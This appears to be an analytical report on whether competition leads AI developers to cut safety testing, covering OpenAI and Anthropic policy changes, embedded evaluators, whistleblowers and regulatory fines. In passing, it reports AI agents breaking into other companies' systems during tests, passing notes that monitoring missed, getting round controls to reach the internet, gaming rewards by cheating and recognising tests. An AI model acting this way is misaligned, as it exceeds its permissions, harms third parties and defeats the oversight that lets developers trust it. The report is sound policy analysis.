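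An independent inspector can still miss a violation if the company knows what the test will look like. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test and switched on the equipment for trapping nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. On the road, the equipment didn't work fully. The US Environmental Protection Agency certified the cars but later found that some 2.0-litre models built between 2009 and 2015 emitted up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

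According to *The Volkswagen Emissions Scandal and the Urge for Collective Punishment*, the institute's article on the case, switching off the emissions-trapping equipment made the cars more attractive to buyers. The magazine *Consumer Reports* found that they used noticeably more fuel when the equipment was working properly. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap between laboratory and road emissions by testing the cars on the road. Volkswagen first blamed a software problem that it said a voluntary recall could fix, but the EPA then discovered that the software was designed to switch the equipment off outside laboratory tests.

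The Volkswagen case shows that passing a test may be poor evidence of how a product behaves in ordinary use, though a single case can't show whether competition led the company to cheat. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect the test, whereas AI models increasingly recognise tests without anyone having designed them to. Even an honest developer's model could therefore pass a safety test and then behave unsafely in ordinary use.

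### Which conditions hold for AI developers

Competition or financial pressure seems most likely to lower safety when profits are thin, buyers can't see the quality of what they buy, the harm falls on outsiders, and inspectors depend on those they inspect. New York's garages met the last two conditions, and their customers also preferred a dishonest inspection. AI developers meet some of these conditions more clearly than others.

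Thin profits are a problem for some developers. OpenAI has heavy losses, while the money Anthropic raised in November could pay for much more safety work. If Keeley's argument applies here, companies with large expected profits should be careful because a disaster would cost them those profits. But this incentive is weak if falling behind would also cost them most of those profits. A bank could keep a valuable local monopoly by being cautious, whereas a leading AI company might lose its position that way.

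The second and third conditions hold for rare catastrophes, but much less for the everyday faults that paying customers notice. Customers may even want less safety, as drivers did at the garages, if a model with weaker filters refuses fewer of their requests.

The fourth condition holds in part, because AI companies largely choose which outside evaluators get access and on what terms. The Gujarat experiment suggests that payment isn't the only way to influence an evaluator. An evaluator the developer doesn't pay may still hesitate to publish a harsh report if the developer can deny it future access.

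## Have AI developers cut safety work because of rivals?

AI companies have shortened tests, withdrawn promises and run powerful models with safeguards switched off. They have also paused training, held back models and moved engineers from products to security. People cite competition as one reason for several of these decisions, but most of them could have other causes.

### Days of testing instead of months

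In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given testers only days to evaluate its new model o3. Testing of GPT-4, released two years earlier, had lasted six months. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, people involved in the new tests told the newspaper that the tests were less thorough and short of resources. Sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

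The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had left out some tests. The company had promised to check whether its models could help someone develop a biological weapon. This can involve fine-tuning, which means training a copy of the model further on specially collected data to see how dangerous it could become. OpenAI had reportedly fine-tuned only older, less capable models for this check. Its safety report on o3-mini gave a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o but none for newer models. A former technical employee also criticised the company for testing unfinished versions of a model and then continuing to develop it.

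OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the versions it tested were almost identical to the ones it released. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no standard required fine-tuning.

Automation could explain much of the time saved. If people once needed six months to run 1,000 checks and a machine now runs the same checks in a week, the company hasn't reduced its testing. But automation can't explain a promised test that nobody ran, so the missing results are better evidence of a shortcut than the shorter schedule. The evidence that rivals were the cause is weaker, because it comes from anonymous sources and a company without close rivals might also hurry to start earning money from a new model.

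A similar complaint had followed the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. In July, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the model's safety tests into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. A fixed launch date can put pressure on testers whether or not a rival is about to release something.

Anthropic has also changed its testing schedule. In a log of updates to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished a round of evaluations three days late in 2024. It then extended the maximum interval between rounds from three months to six, because it thought the shorter interval led to rushed, lower-quality work. This is a sensible reason, but a company that wanted to do less testing could have made the same change. Outsiders would need to compare evaluations from before and after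 the change to know whether they had improved.

A more recent case is disputed. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Even if the newspaper is right, the same people may be doing the same work on other teams.

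### OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals

In the same month as the report about o3, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling the most severe risks. OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

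Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats from advanced technology. One problem is that the condition about overall risk may be easy to meet. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 10% chance of a serious attack. If OpenAI released an equally dangerous model and the same criminals would use whichever one was available, the total would stay at about 10%, and OpenAI could truthfully say it had added almost no risk. If each model attracted different criminals, the total would rise to 19%. OpenAI would have to decide which case was closer to the truth while losing customers to the rival.

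In its favour, the clause warns a careless rival that its advantage may not last, as the threat to speed up does in Fudenberg and Koh's models. The clause also requires OpenAI to tell the public when it is used, which is more open than quietly testing less.

The clause was still in place in September 2026. That May, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to severe risks. In August, it announced that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still used the April 2025 version to classify a new model.

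### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic withdrew a promise in its safety policy and named competition as a reason, the clearest case of a company doing so. It first published the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready.

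The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public promise not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The promise had always included an escape clause, whose history Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was reaching the same level of capability without equivalent protection, in which case it would also press the US government to act. The clause was in a footnote, and many people thought the pledge was binding.

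Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table shows the main differences.

| | Before the rewrite | After the rewrite |
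|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause development and release | No general promise to pause |
| Response to rivals | Start with strong safeguards and lower them if rivals don't match them | Keep existing safeguards and add stronger ones if rivals do or if Anthropic has a clear lead |
| Protecting models from theft by hostile governments | Required at a higher level of capability | Recommended for the whole industry |
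| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Also an overall assessment of risk every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |

The rewrite weakened Anthropic's promises about future models but didn't remove any safeguard already in use. Anthropic kept the protections against chemical and biological weapons that it had introduced in May 2025, including filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The rewrite isn't evidence that the company skipped a test.

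### Anthropic's reasons

The policy gives competition as the main reason. Anthropic argues in it that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. But the policy also says that "this situation has not yet arisen", so Anthropic was preparing for something its rivals might do.

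Anthropic (2026) gives other reasons in its announcement. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous. Slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act on the evidence, but the US government had become more interested in competitiveness and growth. Some of the strongest safeguards may be impossible for one company to put in place alone. The announcement cites a report in which the research organisation RAND describes its highest level of security as "currently not possible".

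That last reason would matter even without rivals. If a company with no competitors had promised to wait for an impossible safeguard, it would have to stop indefinitely and lose the revenue from its next model, so it might abandon the promise for purely commercial reasons.

Williams and Freund also argue that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. This was becoming a practical concern when Anthropic rewrote the policy. On 10 February the company said that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the level at which AI could automate an entry-level researcher's job, but that this was becoming harder to rule out. Reaching it would have required Anthropic to show how it had dealt with the most pressing dangers of a model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, the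 new policy replaced that level with a much higher one. Anthropic had already published a report on the danger of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it hadn't avoided the work, but it no longer had to show that it had made the risk acceptable.

### The appendix on competitors

In an appendix to the new policy, Anthropic explains how it would respond to its rivals once models become "highly capable". Anthropic uses this term for models that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of leading researchers in fields where fast progress could threaten international security.

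| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, available to Anthropic at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

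The appendix contains no promise to delay when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is the case that most worries people who hold the racing view. The first row applies only to a clear leader, but the three leading companies overtake one another within weeks. The second row applies only if every relevant competitor is careful. Similarly, in the Armstrong model, a leader uses its lead for safety and gives up more safety as the lead shrinks.

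The appendix also changes what happens when Anthropic doesn't know how careful its rivals are. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have kept its safeguards until it had reason to lower them. Now it has to add the stronger ones only if it has evidence about its rivals. Companies keep much of their safety work private, so this difference could matter often.

### Critics and later versions

Williams and Freund, writing for the think tank GovAI, disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They worried that Anthropic would become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have sent governments a strong warning, and a report admitting that the risk was too high would attract less attention. They also feared that companies that had copied Anthropic's policy might now weaken their own. In the end they preferred an honest statement of limits to a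 promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept, and they valued the new risk reports. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and largely judges its own progress.

Some harsher critics said that Anthropic's employees had assured them the policy would bind the company, and that people had made career decisions on that basis. They argued that a promise means little if the company can rewrite it whenever it becomes burdensome. Defenders replied that everyone should have expected a new kind of policy to change a lot, and that the people who wrote it had hoped it would lead to regulation.

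Anthropic has revised the policy four times since:

- **Version 3.1 (April)** made it clearer that Anthropic was still free to pause in situations the appendix didn't cover.
- **Version 3.2 (April)** allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.
- **Version 3.3 (May)** revised the definition of a model that could help create new biological or chemical weapons.
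- **Version 3.4 (July)** revised the threshold for automated AI research and required Anthropic to share complete risk reports with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff who have ordinary security clearance.

In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the appendix doesn't require a pause, which leaves the decision to the company. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the latest.

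Under its rewritten policy, Anthropic publishes safety targets that it doesn't treat as firm commitments, and it has met some of them. One was to build a system that could find ways around its filters for biological and chemical weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it finished this in October 2026, almost three months early. The weaker promise therefore hasn't stopped all progress on safeguards, although a company that chooses its own targets can choose ones it expects to meet.

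### Safeguards in the July 2026 incident

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI was running them without some of the safeguards it uses on public models. The company said it had "intentionally not enabled" these safeguards (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Its monitoring also failed to flag what the agents were doing, even though they had been passing notes to one another for months. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its Claude models had gained access to three companies' systems during tests run without the monitoring and filters it applies to public versions.

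A company can have a good reason to switch off a model's filters in a test. If the model refuses every dangerous request, testers can't find out what it could do if someone bypassed the refusals. But a model without filters needs a secure environment and close monitoring, and both companies had failures in these areas. Anthropic had mistakenly given its models internet access, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

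Investigators looked mainly at what the agents did and why. Redwood Research, one of the outside groups that OpenAI brought in, concluded that the agents were pursuing high scores rather than a long-term plan. Both companies partly blamed training that rewards models for completing tasks, because a model can learn to earn the reward by cheating. This doesn't explain why the developers had weak controls.

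Only indirect evidence connects the incident to haste. Alan Chan of GovAI said that too little red-teaming and running models without cyber safeguards were "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents", but he didn't name a case or say that a rival's progress had caused either problem. A company could leave its monitoring weak for months because it was in a hurry, because monitoring was expensive, or because nobody foresaw the danger.

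OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Computing power is one of the scarcest resources in the race, so OpenAI had a reason to do without such monitoring before the break-in. It accepted the overhead afterwards, which shows that a serious incident can outweigh pressure to save computing power, at least for a while.

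### Training pauses and delayed models

In July 2026, employees at the leading companies who signed the statement calling for the means to slow AI development acknowledged that no company could bear the consequences of slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In the following months, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down unilaterally for limited periods.

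| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it did | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| August | OpenAI | Slowed the release of Astra | It couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities |
| September | Anthropic | Disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks | Its models had acted without permission in tests |
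| September | OpenAI | Delayed training of its most powerful models | A model had got round its controls and reached the internet |
| November | Anthropic | Postponed training of its next model by at least six weeks | It wanted to improve security and alignment first |

Racing alone doesn't easily explain OpenAI's decision to slow Astra in August, days after Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Anthropic didn't disclose its training pause until about two weeks later, so OpenAI had no public assurance that its main rival was slowing down. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did have critical abilities in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level, and that it needed stronger safeguards.

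Pressure from staff may have contributed to OpenAI's pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused. Heidecke and several others who had worked on safety or ethics had already gone. This would support the view that staff reward caution, but the model's abilities were reason enough to pause.

The two companies also expanded their safety work. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. OpenAI introduced tools designed to alert its safety staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and to pause the model automatically if staff couldn't resolve the alert within that time.

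Anthropic's delay in November is stronger evidence of restraint because it didn't follow an incident. Amodei described it as proactive, and the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. These people can't work on the next model in the meantime, so the company gave up development work as well as time.

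The delay may still have cost Anthropic little. Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead of its rivals when the company postponed the next model, and Anthropic could keep selling it. Anthropic's shares also rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to cost the company much. A single day's rise is weak evidence, however, because rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption were circulating at the same time.

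Critics of the company weren't satisfied. Days before it went public, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Some safety researchers also believed the company had pushed the industry closer to AI that builds its own successors. The delay addressed some of that criticism, so Anthropic could have acted partly out of concern for its reputation.

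Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Outsiders can check the training delays more easily than Amodei's general statement that Anthropic has given up revenue, but the delays were short compared with the extra year or two he hopes for. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the first pauses "a good first step" and asked for predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify.

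### Telling rivalry from other causes

A company might do less testing because a rival is close, because it wants revenue sooner, or because its tests have become faster. The evidence for each cause should be different.

| Cause | What the record should show |
|---|---|
| Pressure from rivals | The company drops checks when a rival is close or about to launch, and restores them when it has a larger lead |
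| Ordinary commercial motives | The company drops checks before launch dates or fundraising, whatever its rivals are doing |
| Faster methods | Testing takes less time, but the company does the same checks and users don't find more serious faults after release |

The o3 case doesn't fit the third explanation well, because the *Financial Times* reported missing tests as well as a shorter schedule. But the public record isn't enough to distinguish between the other two. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months when it had fewer close rivals than in 2025, as the racing view predicts. Between the GPT-4 and o3 releases, it also acquired far more customers, automated many of its tests and began to release models more often, so comparing the two models can't show which of these changes mattered.

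The pauses in 2026 don't separate them either. Four of the five decisions in the earlier table followed an incident or a worrying test result, so danger seems to have influenced their timing more than the rankings did. Competition may still have had an effect, since the companies might have paused for longer without it.

A better sign of pressure from rivals is whether a company would accept a stricter rule for everyone than it follows alone. Such pressure gives a company a reason to support the common rule while doing less by itself, as the companies in Gan's model would. A company interested only in earning money sooner would normally oppose stricter standards in both cases, and one that had found faster tests would have no need to treat the two cases differently.

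Anthropic fits this pattern. Amodei has proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. Its safety policy also separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for everyone. Other explanations for the difference are possible. Anthropic calls the 14-day wait an experiment, and a leading company might also support a strict rule because it would hurt newcomers more.

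The evidence is therefore strongest that rivals have affected what AI companies are willing to promise. There is weaker but suggestive evidence that rivals have caused companies to skip tests, and no public evidence that they caused the July incident. Anthropic's current delay could provide a more direct test. If a competitor takes the lead before January and Anthropic resumes training without meeting its security and alignment goals, rivalry will be a likely reason. If Anthropic falls behind and still extends the delay, that will be better evidence of restraint than its decision to pause while it was ahead.

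## How likely is an AI developer to be caught, and what would it cost?

Researchers could estimate how many athletes who dope go undetected by comparing anonymous surveys with test results. Nobody has comparable figures for AI developers, so the best available approach is to examine the ways a shortcut could be discovered and what each would miss.

### What companies publish about themselves

Readers who know which tests a developer promised can notice when a result is missing, as with the biological tests absent from OpenAI's report on o3-mini. But they can't tell when a developer has skipped a test that nobody promised, or has described a cautious finding more favorably than it warranted.

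In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic expressed more doubt in a private version of the report. There it put the likeliest figure just under two and considered a figure above two plausible, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

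Outsiders know this because Anthropic had shown the private version to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public sentence may well have been true, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the company was to the threshold.

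### Staff who speak out

Employees can see shortcuts that never appear in a report, such as a dropped test or a switched-off monitor. They also work with models the company uses only internally. The newspaper story about OpenAI's shortened tests of o3 came from people like these.

Employees who report safety concerns have some protection. In January, OpenAI (2026) published a policy that bans retaliation, offers an anonymous reporting line and confirms that employees may go to government agencies. It still forbids them to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect the same month. It bars developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to their superiors or the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The law doesn't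 list journalists or outside evaluators among the people employees can safely tell.

AIWI, a group that advises whistleblowers at AI companies, warns that raising a concern internally may increase the risk of retaliation. It cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. People who use official internal channels can therefore still face retaliation. Whether they face it more often than other whistleblowers depends on how many people report internally. If 95% did, for example, their rate of retaliation could be lower than everyone else's.

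At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for it.

OpenAI said that an investigation had found a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out (AP, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It gave few details. The company described a pattern of misconduct in handling information but didn't link it to METR or to the break-in (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

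The three researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI told her the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, says the company had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and that she later asked the IT department to end that access. When she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' written reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. The letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything and checked with his managers throughout. All three deny leaking a story about the monitoring of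 OpenAI's Astra model.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish, and a company with dangerous technology has good reason to enforce confidentiality. But the effect on detection depends on what the remaining employees believe. Suppose ten people know about a shortcut and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 40%. If fear halves each person's chance of reporting, the overall chance falls to 22%.

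According to the letter, the dismissals have already made colleagues afraid to speak. It calls on OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. This would help under either account, because employees who have to guess what is allowed will probably avoid even some permitted contact. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives also asked Altman to protect whistleblowers.

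### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers usually examined a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. They also miss weaknesses in a company's procedures, such as a monitor that doesn't cover every internal use of a model. An embedded evaluator could in principle compare the tests a company planned with those it ran, even for models the company never releases. Any inspection is less informative if the model can recognise tests.

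Anthropic started first, announcing in October that it was giving six people from METR roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment staff, including company laptops, office space and internal tools (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in the largest banks.

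OpenAI followed on 16 November with four outside groups. The table compares Anthropic's terms with OpenAI's terms for two of these groups, Transluce and Apollo Research. Transluce describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's description at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
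|---|---|---|---|
| Team or period | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only |
| What the company may remove or ask to remove | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
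| What the evaluator may say about removals | Whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Anthropic can't veto METR's publications. OpenAI's assessors also write their own reports, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets a disclosure period before publication, and the company can ask for delays. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. If Transluce found that OpenAI had skipped a safety check on one of these models, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the unredacted findings, but it couldn't tell the public.

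The other two groups are METR and Goodfire. METR will first look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. A shortcut in a different run would be outside that scope. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but also plans to publish some findings.

Conversations with staff are the most restricted source. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo Research that managers cut a six-week test to two. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions, but readers would not learn what the engineer said.

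In September, Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce writes that its own access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo can talk only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance, unless the company agrees to more. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

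Mowshowitz thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise but is still welcome, since nobody forced OpenAI to set it up. The dismissed researchers had feared that their firing might be used to end the company's work with METR or to restrict outside auditors. METR's work has continued, and although the access is narrower than promised, no public evidence links this to the dismissals.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

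Even a well-placed evaluator may be unable to show the public what it found. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, not just the narrow categories it had described three weeks earlier. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers.

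A committee of British MPs asked for the full version. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused. White (2026) wrote on 4 December that the company accepts this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked again the same day, this time for a confidential copy. Byrne (2026) added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition before public safety.

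Anthropic's argument for removing details from the published version is somewhat persuasive, because if the details would help rivals build dangerous systems sooner, removing them protects the public as well as the company's lead. The argument is a weaker reason to withhold a confidential copy from a committee, unless Anthropic expects a leak. Rivalry can also lower the chance of being caught, because a company with closer competitors can reasonably call more information too sensitive to release.

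Gyges (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a building that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubts that METR has enough people for the task, and points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. This doesn't mean that METR's findings are wrong, and it has published one that Anthropic had presented more favourably. But AI developers still choose their auditors, and in Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly after factories could no longer choose and pay them.

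### Incident reports and regulators

A law that requires incident reports can expose a shortcut after it has caused visible trouble. Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents the law lists involve physical harm, but the list also includes a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer that skips a check doesn't have to file an incident report if no listed incident follows.

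SB 53 partly covers internal models too, by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the summaries can be no better than the assessments, which California doesn't send inspectors to check.

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents about general-purpose models, evaluate the models and restrict their sale. An evaluation could reveal weak safeguards in a released model, and the documents could show that the developer never ran certain tests. The Act is harder to apply to models that a company has not released, because it exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems.

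The chance of detection varies greatly with the kind of shortcut. A fault that harms users of a public model will probably be discovered, but a hurried test of an internal model may not be unless an employee speaks out or an evaluator has access to the relevant records.

### Fines in Europe, California and New York

The maximum fines are easier to compare.

| Law | What a developer can be fined for | Maximum fine |
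|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Breaching the duties of a provider of general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Failing to publish or follow its own safety framework, making false statements about catastrophic risk or failing to report an incident | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Breaching similar duties on safety frameworks and incident reports | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

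New York's legislature originally voted for fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, but amendments agreed with the governor, Kathy Hochul, cut them to $1 million and $3 million.

SB 53 turns some voluntary promises into rules by letting the state fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but a developer can avoid that fine by promising less. Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause less than two months after the law took effect, though the possible fine is unlikely to be the reason, because $1 million is small for a company of its size.

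The Commission may soon use its new powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed break-ins by their agents. An investigation can uncover shortcuts even if it ends without a fine, but it can also fail if the research exemption turns out to cover what happened.

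### California's suit and the White House accord

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in. The state argues that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. Such a suit can make a developer pay for harm to people who were never its customers, which raises the developer's share of the harm in the decision rule. It can also improve detection, since the state's lawyers can demand internal records that evaluators aren't allowed to publish. If the court defines proper care, other developers will have a clearer standard to meet. But OpenAI may win, and even a large award has limited effect on a company that couldn't pay for a true catastrophe.

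Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord sets no penalty for breaking this pledge, so a company that does so faces only embarrassment and whatever pressure the government chooses to apply. The pledge also leaves companies a lot of room in how they meet it. OpenAI presents its four assessors as fulfilling the accord, and Mowshowitz thinks this is plausibly true, even though the same programme falls well short of Altman's own promise.

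### A fine against a trillion-dollar prize

The decision rule shows that these fines are small compared with the possible winnings. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the prize gap is $1 trillion and a shortcut adds one percentage point to a developer's chance of winning. The shortcut is then worth an expected $10 billion. If the developer has a turnover of $50 billion, the largest European fine is $1.5 billion. The developer's expected gain would therefore be $8.5 billion even if it were certain to be caught.

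A regulator that caught every shortcut would need to fine the developer $10 billion, or 20% of its turnover, to remove the gain from taking one. If it caught only a tenth of them, the fine would have to be $100 billion, or twice the turnover. A fine for a single violation under SB 53 would deter the developer only from shortcuts that added less than one in a million to its chance of winning.

The fine matters more when the shortcut's gain is small. If the gain is a tenth of a percentage point, the shortcut is worth $1 billion, and the European fine deters it when the chance of being caught is above two in three. The fine also matters more when the prize gap is smaller. If the gap were $150 billion, a $1.5 billion fine that was sure to be imposed would cancel the original gain of one percentage point.

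Losing ground in the race would hurt the developer far more than the fine. Suppose the developer has a 33% chance of winning without the shortcut and 34% with it, and that being caught brings the European fine and also lowers its chance of winning. The table again excludes the developer's share of any harm.

| What happens if the developer is caught | Cost of being caught | Shortcut pays while the chance of being caught is below |
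|---|---|---|
| Fine only | $1.5 billion | Pays even if detection is certain |
| Fine, and customers leave, which lowers its chance of winning by 5 points | $51.5 billion | 19% |
| Fine, and it loses access to a major market, which lowers its chance by 20 points | $201.5 billion | 5% |
| Fine, and it is out of the race | $341.5 billion | 3% |

Customers can impose the second of these costs without a regulator, but they are least likely to do so when the developer uses a model only internally or when the danger falls on people other than customers.

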